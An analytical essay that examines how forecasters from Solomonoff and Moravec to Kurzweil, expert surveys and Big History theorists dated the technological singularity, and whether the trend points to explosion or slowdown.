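Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. If society then spent $10 million a year, the community would double in 5.3 years, again in 2.8 and again in 1.4, and reach infinity after about 11 years, in 2036. This date also depends on someone having worked out how to write the software, and Solomonoff thought a general theory of problem solving could take 1 to 50 years.

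He did not take the infinity literally and claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. This concession is smaller than it appears, because in his equations c reaches 100 only about six weeks before t*. By then computing has become almost 9,000 times cheaper, compared with about seven times at the ordinary rate. The equations also leave out the time needed to build factories. A large community of machine researchers might design a better chip in a week, but somebody would still have to build the plant to make it.

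### How much computing equals a brain

Moravec spent three decades estimating the hardware that a machine would need to match a person. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) he describes how his figures changed:

| Time of estimate | Operations per second for a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
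| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between the last two rows, the estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold and the price limit fell tenfold, so the computing power required per dollar rose a hundredfold. The date hardly changed because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

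The figure of 100 trillion is scaled up from an estimate for the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second.

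Scaling by volume gives a later date than scaling by number of neurons. Moravec's 1998 essay estimates that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would therefore give 1 trillion instructions per second, and at one doubling a year the date would come about seven years sooner. He preferred volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

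Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a thirtieth of the power that Moravec assigned to a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction Kasparov could apply, so any estimate for the brain would pass the same test if a suitable fraction were assumed.

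The price limit has an even larger effect on the date. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate, and he expected their successors to exceed it within a decade. But he chose the 2020s because he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. Since his date is for cheap hardware, a laboratory willing to spend more would not have to wait until then.

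Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, relied on the same hardware trend. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising that AI would arrive within thirty years.

His essay also shows how much estimates of the gap between computers and the brain varied. At a workshop in 1992, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. With a doubling every 18 months, computers would close the first gap in 2007 and the second in 2042. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of 10 to 40 years. Vinge thought that if the larger gap was right, the singularity might never come, rather than just come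 later than his window, because hardware progress might level off before machines could take over their own design.

Hardware may not be the main obstacle. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI research, argued in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Other forecasters added a delay for software to their hardware dates. AI Impacts lists a 1988 forecast by David Waltz, who expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years. Nobody has a trend line for this delay, so its length is a guess, while the hardware date is calculated.

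### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind 2045 from Kurzweil's 2005 book, and *Halfway to the Singularity*, a 2025 essay discussed below, supplies the estimate for a single brain and the final multiple:

1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. All living people together, rounded up to ten billion, perform about 10²⁶.
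2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. The world will spend $1 trillion a year on computation by 2030, which is a billion purchases of $1,000 each.
4. The computers made in one year in the early 2030s will therefore perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A trillion dollars will buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

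Kurzweil placed the singularity at the fifth step. On the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls it a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" and repeats the figure of a billion. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) notes that he never explains why the multiple is a billion rather than a million or a trillion. AI Impacts likewise describes the threshold as a guess about how much computation would disrupt society.

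Kurzweil's factor of a billion may simply follow from the budget. A trillion dollars buys a billion $1,000 computers, so the threshold falls in the year when one such computer matches all of humanity. That milestone is memorable, but the calculation doesn't connect it with a change in how people live. If Kurzweil had chosen the year when the computing power produced annually first equals that of all human brains, the same curve would have given the early 2030s.

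Kurzweil made a separate prediction that a machine would reach human level by 2029, as shown by passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. He set out detailed rules for the test in 2002, for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The prediction concerns the abilities of one machine and depends on progress in software as well as hardware. Kurzweil believed that the knowledge needed for the software was also growing exponentially. A machine could pass the test in 2029 even if computation never became cheap enough to meet the 2045 threshold.

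### Moving the threshold

Kurzweil's figures rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between about 2032 and 2045. That takes 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months, whereas Moravec's fastest rate was one every 12 months. Kurzweil assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking, but even this exponential of an exponential has no t*.

The curve is so steep that a reader who accepts it can disagree widely with Kurzweil about the threshold and still get a date in the 2040s. A threshold 1,000 times lower would change 2045 to about 2041, and one 1,000 times higher would change it to about 2049.

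Measured prices do not support so steep a curve. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's 2005 trend implied about 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 in 2023, but the data in his own 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, fall short by two orders of magnitude. Starting from 10¹⁴ in 2023 and applying Moravec's three historical rates gives much later dates, even with spending at the full trillion dollars a year:

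| Doubling time | Threshold 1,000 times lower | Kurzweil's threshold | Threshold 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2053 | 2063 | 2073 |
| 18 months | 2068 | 2083 | 2098 |
| 2 years | 2083 | 2103 | 2123 |

Price-performance would have to double every six or seven months from its 2023 level to reach the original threshold in 2045. *Halfway to the Singularity* predicts at most 10¹⁹ operations per second for $1,000 in that year, far below that threshold, and gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as more likely. The lower range implies a doubling time of at least three years, slower than any of Moravec's rates, and the essay does not show how it derives this range.

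The same price data fit Moravec's forecast better. He estimated that matching a brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and $1,000 bought roughly that much computing power in 2023, within the decade he had named. The match is loose because the 2023 entry is a Google chip specialised for AI, and Moravec warned that specialised chips are much less powerful as general computers. Moravec's forecast is still on schedule by these prices, while Kurzweil's is a hundredfold behind because his estimate for the brain is a hundred times higher.

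Published estimates for the brain differ by much more than that. Kendiukhov cites a range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, with a median of 10¹⁹. If computing power doubles every 18 months, going from the bottom of the range to the top takes 57 years. Kendiukhov uses the median to illustrate his own model. The fastest computers around 2020 performed about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so computers would need another ten years to reach the median. In his model, machines then design their successors, and intelligence goes to infinity in another 2.2 years.

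Even when a model has a true t*, the date therefore still depends largely on the choice of threshold. Ordinary exponential growth towards the level of a brain takes up 10 of the 12 years in Kendiukhov's example and 40 of the 51 years in Solomonoff's calculation. The runaway growth that gives the singularity its name takes up only the remaining two years in the first and 11 in the second.

### What Kurzweil kept and what he changed

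Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* still names 2045 and emphasises the falling price of computation, but *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that the book no longer says how far the price will fall. The publisher's description of the book now defines the singularity as connecting human brains directly with AI and so "enhancing our intelligence a millionfold". According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, a brain–computer interface would make this connection, using anywhere from several million channels to tens of millions.

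The million and the earlier billion measure different things, so the old threshold can't be converted into the new one. The new event also depends on surgery, neuroscience and regulation, which a price curve for computers does little to predict. The year stayed at 2045 even though computing fell a hundredfold behind the forecast and the definition of the event changed. The 2024 version also gives readers much less to check than the 2005 version, which included the arithmetic behind the date.

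Kurzweil's earlier forecasts suggest that he tends to foresee the direction of change but misjudge its speed. Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong checked 172 predictions he made in 1999 for 2009, and judged 42 per cent true and 46 per cent false. Of 105 predictions for 2019, they judged 24 per cent true and 67 per cent false. But many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020. If his later dates follow the same pattern, they are more likely to be too early than too late.

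### Whether the loop sustains itself

An intelligence explosion requires machines to speed up the research that produces better machines, with each gain leading to another at least as large. Kendiukhov suggests looking for faster-than-exponential growth, which curves upward on a logarithmic scale, and thinks it could appear before machines match people. Solomonoff's equations provide a more specific sign, which is that the time it takes for the cost of computing to halve should itself be cut in half once there are as many machine researchers as human ones.

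By these tests, hardware prices up to 2023 do not support a runaway. They fell more slowly than Kurzweil's accelerating curve required. But prices are only part of the evidence, because AI can also improve through better software or developers spending more on each system.

The share of research done by machines can also be misleading. If machines do 80 per cent of the work instantly and every human researcher moves to the remaining 20 per cent, research goes at most five times as fast. At 90 per cent, the limit is ten times. If the share then stops rising, progress is faster but has no t*. Solomonoff avoided this limit by assuming that a machine could replace a researcher completely. A high share is therefore evidence of useful automation, but it suggests a self-sustaining loop only if the remaining human work keeps shrinking and progress keeps accelerating.

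Broader economic data suggest that earlier computers did not drive runaway growth. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that American productivity rose by 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 per cent over the equally long period from 1985 to 2019, although computing power grew enormously in that time. The economist Robert Gordon attributed the weak growth of the 2000s to innovations that offered new entertainment and communication instead of replacing labour.

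Under that explanation, AI could still have a different effect because it can replace labour. The essay cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will raise productivity by a total of 16 to 33 per cent over one or two decades, and a McKinsey forecast of up to 3.5 to 4 per cent a year. Even at McKinsey's rate, productivity would grow exponentially, doubling in about two decades. The productivity record ends in 2019, so it cannot show whether later AI systems have begun to speed up their own development.

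### Human-level AI and the evolutionary date

In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev are almost certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2027–2029. They base this on the fact that these years "surprisingly coincide" with the dates Korotayev derived from the milestone lists, not on computing power.

The coincidence is weaker evidence than they suggest. The Modis–Kurzweil list is compatible with dates from about 2004 to 2057, so almost any AI forecast for the first half of this century would agree with it. The agreement would also be stronger evidence if the same process produced both dates, but a delay in AI research would push back the AI date without changing the spacing of past milestones.

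Akaev and colleagues describe the era of singularity as a period of 15 to 20 years in which humanity could develop along several different paths, and they expect a "symbiosis" of people and AI to keep humanity on a progressive path. Counted from 2027–2029, that period would end between 2042 and 2049. The range includes Kurzweil's 2045 but comes from a different argument, which does not require computation to reach a particular price.

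## Dates from expert surveys and collected predictions

Some dates come from surveys of people who work on AI, which researchers have run since 1972. Most of these surveys are about human-level AI, not a singularity. In their 2012–13 survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because it would have associated their questionnaire with particular groups. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year the 170 respondents gave for a 50 per cent chance of this was 2040.

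Writers often treat such a date as a singularity date because they expect Good's intelligence explosion to follow soon afterwards, but the respondents were less sure that it would. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the human level, and a 75 per cent chance within 30 years. If machines reached the human level in 2040, that would mean a 10 per cent chance by 2042 and a 75 per cent chance by 2070. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported similar estimates for an explosive acceleration of technology. The median was 20 per cent within two years of human-level AI and 80 per cent within 30, the same as in 2016 and 2022. Respondents' dates for a singularity could therefore be decades later than their dates for human-level AI.

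### How the question changes the date

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and Grace and colleagues cover the next two. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports it. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation.

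| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates in the two columns should be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ by more than half a century. They suggest that respondents may become more cautious after thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon, or may be estimating when employers would use the machines, although they were asked to consider only feasibility.

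The dates also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents a probability and asked for a year, and gave the other half a year and asked for a probability. In 2023 the first group's forecasts put a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task at about 2040, and the second group's at about 2057. The published date of 2047 averages all the individual forecasts, with equal weight on the two forms. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, and the 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

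That shift came after the release of ChatGPT, and it was much larger than the change in more specific forecasts. Both surveys included the same 32 narrower tasks, and the expected dates for these became one year earlier on average. Distant dates have more room to move, and researchers probably know more about the narrower tasks. Before ChatGPT, the general date had hardly changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a date of 2060 from a survey in late 2019. Among a small group who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant.

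The forecast date depends just as much on how the technology is defined. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast was 25 years for machines that could do 90 per cent of the tasks people are paid for and 50 years for 99 per cent, which moved the date from 2043 to 2068. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the website Cybernews, which asked about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. About 22 per cent of the 103 researchers thought such a system already existed, and the median forecast was three to five years away. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but it shows how far a looser definition can bring the date forward.

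The dates also depend on who is asked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues got earlier dates from respondents at the conference on human-level AI than from those at the two general conferences. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. Only 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted for the 2024 survey replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

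Robin Hanson asked roughly ten experts how far their own subfields had come towards human abilities in the previous 20 years, instead of asking them to predict the future, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). Nearly all whose subfields had not already passed the human level answered less than 10 per cent. At that pace, covering the full distance would take more than 200 years. The method draws on what experts have seen, but it assumes steady progress, and similar questions in the 2016 survey did not seem to give such late dates.

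The Forecasting Research Institute collects specific forecasts from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, and measures their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80 per cent. Someone who held both median views would see a 40 per cent chance of it arriving by 2050, and would therefore put the date for an even chance later.

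In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus estimated that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028. Their estimate had moved later since 2025, whereas AI Impacts' date for AI that can do all tasks, a higher standard, has become earlier with every survey. The two trends are compatible because they come from different questions, people and periods.

### Ninety-five published predictions

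Müller and Bostrom warned that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. The median in their own survey was about 27 years ahead. Much of the evidence for this pattern comes from *How We’re Predicting AI* (2012), in which Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 AI predictions published since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had gathered the predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

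Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a prediction gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year, and if it gave a range, he used the middle, so Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence or for a partial form of AI, Armstrong used it unchanged. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgement, because they could mean either a range centred 15 years away or a date 30 years away.

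The most common lead time was 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 34 of the 95 predictions. Good moved his date later as time passed, so the predicted event remained about two decades away. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources, Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he had moved the date to the early 1990s, more than 20 years away.

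A forecaster might choose such a date because it is close enough to be interesting but too distant to be proved wrong soon. But a constant lead time can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always give it an even chance of arriving within about the next 23 years. The pattern is a problem mainly for people who claim to be following a trend towards a fixed date.

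Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same lead times, with 34 per cent and 39 per cent falling in the 16-to-25-year range. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the column they had used recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Nothing in the data classified the people themselves as experts. Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and Schmidhuber therefore appeared in both groups. The supposed experts also included Brad Darrach, a journalist who in 1970 quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting human-level intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title as Grace's.

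Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation. The share giving a date 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 per cent among researchers working directly on artificial general intelligence, 47 per cent among futurists, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among everyone else. These groups are small, but they differ, unlike those in the earlier comparison. The people most committed to building general AI expected it soonest, which may reflect better knowledge or the optimism that led them to choose the work.

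### Old predictions and new ones

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala found that these had lead times similar to those of the whole collection, and concluded that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that this reasoning is flawed because predictions with short lead times fail first.

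Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. If AI had still not arrived by 2011, six of the nine predictions would have failed: all three 10-year predictions, two of the 20-year predictions and one of the 30-year predictions. The failed predictions would have shorter timelines on average than the whole set, even though people predicted the same timelines each decade. If failed predictions instead resemble the whole set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, newer predictions must tend to have shorter timelines than older ones.

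Comparing lead times directly avoids this problem. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. Predictions made before and after 2000 had similar lead times, with differences small enough to be due to chance. But most of the predictions come from a span of only about twenty years, so the comparison can't show much about the long run.

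All six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. But early researchers as a whole may have been less optimistic. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists, and Muehlhauser reports that 42 per cent expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years. People are more likely to publish a prediction if its date is exciting. AI Impacts estimates that public predictions are roughly a decade earlier than the answers similar people give in surveys.

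### Predictions and lifespans

Some critics suspect that people predict the technology that would save them from death will arrive just in time for them to benefit. Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, traced the idea to a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes had looked up people who publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, each expected this to happen at about the time they turned seventy. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

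Kelly made a new list of predictions of the singularity and named the pattern after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar. Half of the dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. Kurzweil, born in 1948, fits Kelly's rule because he would be 97 in 2045, his predicted date. He doesn't fit Maes's because he turned seventy 27 years before that date. One reader objected that Kelly's list gave single years for people who had published wide ranges. It listed 2004 for Bostrom, although he had spread his estimate over the whole century and beyond.

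Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people's predictions fall near the end of their own lives, using 55 predictions for which they could estimate the person's life expectancy. Only 12, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the 60 years their chart covers, about 17 per cent would have done so. AI Impacts looked at whether older people predicted much shorter waits than younger ones, as they would if people aimed for the end of their own lives. In its 65 predictions, the correlation between age and waiting time was −0.017, practically zero.

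These tests count against Maes's version, in which predicted dates fall near the end of the predictor's life. Kelly's law is looser because it covers any date within the predictor's lifetime, so a 30-year-old can satisfy it with almost any date in the next half-century. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that human-level AI would not in itself save anyone from dying, so the effect could still exist for predictions of mind uploading or the singularity. Schmidhuber's hope of living to see his Omega point may be an example.

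### Whether the answers are independent

The published predictions come from a narrow group of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011–12. The futurists discussed the singularity with one another, and one of them co-founded the institute that commissioned the collection. Since the collection also includes Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Schmidhuber, it can't independently support their dates.

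The conference surveys reach many more people outside that circle. They are a reasonable guide to what AI researchers believe, but it is harder to tell where those beliefs come from. A respondent who has read that the singularity is due in 2045 might give a similar year without making a separate estimate, and even thousands of such answers would add no evidence for that date.

Some results suggest that respondents don't simply repeat famous dates. Müller and Bostrom report a vote at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held a year after Kurzweil's book appeared. Of 123 people, 100 thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so. The large shift in AI Impacts' dates after ChatGPT also suggests that researchers were reacting to new systems. But they were all reacting to the same few systems, so their thousands of answers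 are far from independent evidence.

In the 2023 survey, researchers put the automation of all tasks in 2047, only two years after Kurzweil's date of 2045. They put the automation of all occupations in 2116, but few people cite that date as evidence about the singularity.

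## Whether the date marks an explosion or a slowdown

Authors who place the singularity in the same few decades disagree about what it will bring. Kurzweil expects technology to keep accelerating through 2045. Korotayev gets 2029 from the same milestones Kurzweil plotted, but he expects the pace of change to fall in the long run. Nazaretyan thinks civilisation will either collapse or enter a new stage around the middle of the century. Modis, who compiled the milestones, concluded in 2002 that the pace of change had already peaked around 1990.

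### Why acceleration might continue

Kurzweil accepts that progress in any one technology eventually levels off, but he argues that another technology then takes over. When vacuum tubes could not get much smaller, engineers switched to transistors and later to integrated circuits, and computing kept getting cheaper. A speaker in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) called such a sequence a "cascade of S-curves". If Kurzweil is right, slower progress in one field is weak evidence that technology as a whole is slowing.

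The cascade continues only if a replacement is available each time. Modis's 2002 paper also divides history into a cascade of seven smaller S-curves, from the formation of the galaxy to modern science, but he fitted one large S-curve to the whole as well. According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, the same milestones can represent either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

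Kurzweil and Modis disagree about whether the large curve has a ceiling. The early milestones can't settle this because a logistic curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential one.

### Collapse or Threshold 9

Nazaretyan wrote in 2017, in a passage that Korotayev quotes, that around mid-century "the hyperbole turns into a vertical". The speed of evolution would then tend to infinity and the time between major transitions would shrink to zero. He connected this moment with Threshold 9 and expected it to be much more profound than the agricultural or modern revolutions.

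He bases his fear of collapse on a theory he calls techno-humanitarian balance. The more powerful a society's tools and weapons become, the better its people must be at restraining their use, and societies that fail to keep up destroy themselves. If technology accelerates towards a vertical, restraint has to improve just as fast. The outcome then depends partly on what people learn, and Harper reports that Nazaretyan proposed a worldwide curriculum to prepare future generations. Another Big Historian, Elise Bohan, expects the transition to lead to transhumanism, the use of technology to alter human beings.

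The danger Nazaretyan describes is plausible without the curve, since nuclear weapons already posed it in the 1950s. Only his date depends on the curve, and Korotayev disputes it. Nazaretyan claimed that several researchers had independently and almost unanimously arrived at a date in the middle of the century. But one of them, the economist Graeme Snooks, had not calculated a date, and Kurzweil had not extended the line in his graph. Panov's calculation for the whole series gave 2004, although his separate date for human history was 2064.

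### The inflection reading

Korotayev expects a slowdown because world population stopped following its hyperbolic curve about five decades before that curve's singularity date (t*). Milestone rates follow nearly the same equation, so he expects them to slow in the same way. He sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by several orders of magnitude around 2029. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2023), he repeats that the slowdown had already begun some decades before the singularity date.

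Population is a useful precedent because people measured it as it fell below its hyperbolic curve. But it did so because families had fewer children, which does not directly limit inventions. The link between population and milestones also suggests a slowdown milder than a fall in the milestone rate. If that rate is proportional to population, as Fomin's work suggests, it should have doubled since 1974, as population has. It should not fall until population does, which the United Nations expects in the 2080s.

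The pace of milestones can therefore stop accelerating without slowing down. Korotayev's equation gives one milestone about every five years by 2019. If the pace had reached that level and then stayed constant, it would no longer follow the hyperbola, but milestones would still arrive nine times as often as they did between 1950 and 1995.

The equation cannot show whether the date marks an explosion or a slowdown, because it contains none of the limits that would end the trend. Bellina and colleagues warn against using their fitted values for long-term prediction, because the smooth curve and a model that moves in steps diverge more near the singularity. Anyone who expects a slowdown needs separate evidence about what limits change.

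### What might hold change back

David LePoire, Korotayev's co-editor, tries to identify the limits in a 2013 article that Korotayev quotes. He names the rising cost of energy, scarce natural resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics, and the need to spend more on the environment. LePoire counts three major phases so far (life, humans and technological civilisation). Since a logistic curve is only halfway up at its inflection point, he suggests that three more could follow at a slower pace. He expects the next one to include people enhanced by biotechnology and computers. Kurzweil now expects something close to this in 2045, so he and LePoire may disagree more about the pace of change than about where it leads.

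*Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, by LePoire, compares society to early nuclear physicists who moved two halves of a plutonium core as close together as they dared. They learned more as the halves came closer, but two accidents released lethal radiation. Similarly, faster change brings more new technology until people can no longer adapt to it.

LePoire imagines two alternative histories to find out where the limit lies. In a world without coal and oil, wood runs short in the late nineteenth century, and progress slows before reaching today's level. In a world that adopted cheap nuclear power after the Second World War, change could continue to accelerate for longer if energy is the limit. If the limit is how quickly institutions adapt, the slowdown would come anyway, though under less environmental stress. LePoire does not decide between these causes, and says that such thought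 experiments can offer insight but no firm answer.

LePoire thinks a slowdown would have benefits. When hot metal cools slowly, its atoms can settle into a more orderly arrangement with fewer defects. A slower society would likewise have time to test new technologies and deal with risks it had neglected, and skills and equipment would take longer to become obsolete. Complexity could still increase, but more of it would be hidden inside components, as when a smartphone makes complicated software easy to use. LePoire also considers utopia, chaos and collapse possible, so he is describing what a slowdown would be like more than predicting one.

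His best historical example is physics, whose major topics developed fastest in the early to mid-twentieth century. Kurzweil could answer that this is one S-curve in the cascade. Panov's view falls between theirs. After calculating his date of 2004, he began to study the slowdown of science. According to Harper, Panov expects research to shift from discovery to application, but also expects AI to help provide a new means of discovery.

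### Modis's forecast as a test

Modis, who made the most specific forecast of a slowdown, supports it with an analogy to cream mixing into a cup of coffee. The separate layers are easy to describe, and so is the final mixture, but the swirls in between are complex. In his 2026 paper, Modis treats complexity as the rate at which entropy, or disorder, increases, so complexity rises and then falls as entropy follows an S-curve. He acknowledges that this relationship doesn't hold rigorously in every case. The analogy also gives no reason to expect a peak in this century, particularly as the Earth, unlike the cup, constantly receives energy from the Sun.

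The statistical case for a slowdown was modest in 2002. Modis reports a confidence level of 70 per cent for the logistic curve and 30 per cent for the exponential. The 30 per cent means that, if the exponential were correct, data would fit it at least this badly about 30 per cent of the time, so he had not ruled it out. The clearest sign of a slowdown was the 45-year gap between the milestones of 1950 and 1995, compared with about 29 years on his exponential and about 42 on his logistic curve. He also had to assign error margins to the twentieth-century milestones arbitrarily, because only one list contained them.

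A logistic curve implies that the decline will mirror the rise. Modis concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life, with another 15 billion years to go. Data from before a peak can't show that the two sides will match. His own smaller S-curves also show that a steady pace need not be a final peak, since milestones came at a fairly constant rate for almost 800 million years, then began to speed up again about 20 million years ago.

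Modis published a forecast that people could check. He counts from 2000 in the 2002 paper and from the last milestone, in 1995, in his 2020 update. Some of the dates below come from adding up the gaps he gives.

| Milestone | Exponential, 2002 paper | Exponential, 2020 update | Logistic, 2002 paper | Logistic, 2020 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 2013 | 2008 | 2038 | 2033 |
| Second | 2020 | 2015 | 2083 | 2078 |
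| Third | 2023 | 2018 | 2152 | 2147 |

By 2026, all the dates predicted by the exponential curve had passed. Modis (2012) had pointed out that the curve implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. He has counted only one since 1995, the arrival of AI in 2023, so by his count the exponential forecast has failed.

The logistic forecast has not done well either. The AI milestone came ten years before the updated date of 2033. It came 28 years after the previous milestone, while the gap before that was 45 years. By Modis's measure, change therefore kept accelerating after 1990, when he thought it had peaked.

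His 2026 paper fits a new logistic curve to 14 milestones of human history. The curve's constants put the peak in roughly 2015, about seven-tenths of the way from the internet milestone to the AI milestone. That is 25 years later than the peak in his first paper, published 24 years earlier, and each peak fell about a decade before he was writing. The two papers use different lists of milestones, so the comparison is imperfect, but a peak that moves later by about as many years as have passed between papers is weak evidence that change has begun to slow.

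### Who decides what counts as a milestone

The test also depends on Modis's decision to separate AI from nanotechnology and bioengineering. In the 2020 update, he expected one milestone, in about 2033, to combine AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. By 2026 he had grouped AI with big data and social media, and moved nanotechnology and bioengineering to another milestone around 2050. If he had kept the original combination, the forecast for 2033 would still be open.

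Someone who favoured the exponential curve could move the date the other way. Social media already had more than a billion users in 2012, and dating the milestone to that year would make the gap 17 years. That is much closer to the exponential curve's 13 years than to the logistic curve's 38.

Modis admits that choosing milestones is subjective, but says Nobel laureates and other reputable sources corroborated his choices. Their agreement helps establish that AI is important, but not whether its milestone belongs in 2012, 2023 or 2033. A fairer test would have people who don't know the forecasts choose and date the events, using a rule fixed in advance.

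### Signs of slowing and signs of speeding up

Korotayev cites work by the physicist Jonathan Huebner as part of the evidence that technological progress is slowing. In 2005 Huebner counted more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the yearly number by world population. This rate peaked in 1873. He also found that American patents per person had peaked in 1915.

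Kurzweil objected that the list of innovations was arbitrary. The futurist John Smart replied that much innovation now takes place inside machines and systems, where historians are less likely to notice it. Huebner divided the number of innovations by world population, which grew more than fourfold between 1873 and 2005, so the total could have quadrupled while the number per person fell. His result suggests that each person contributes fewer listed innovations, which is compatible with faster change for the world as a whole.

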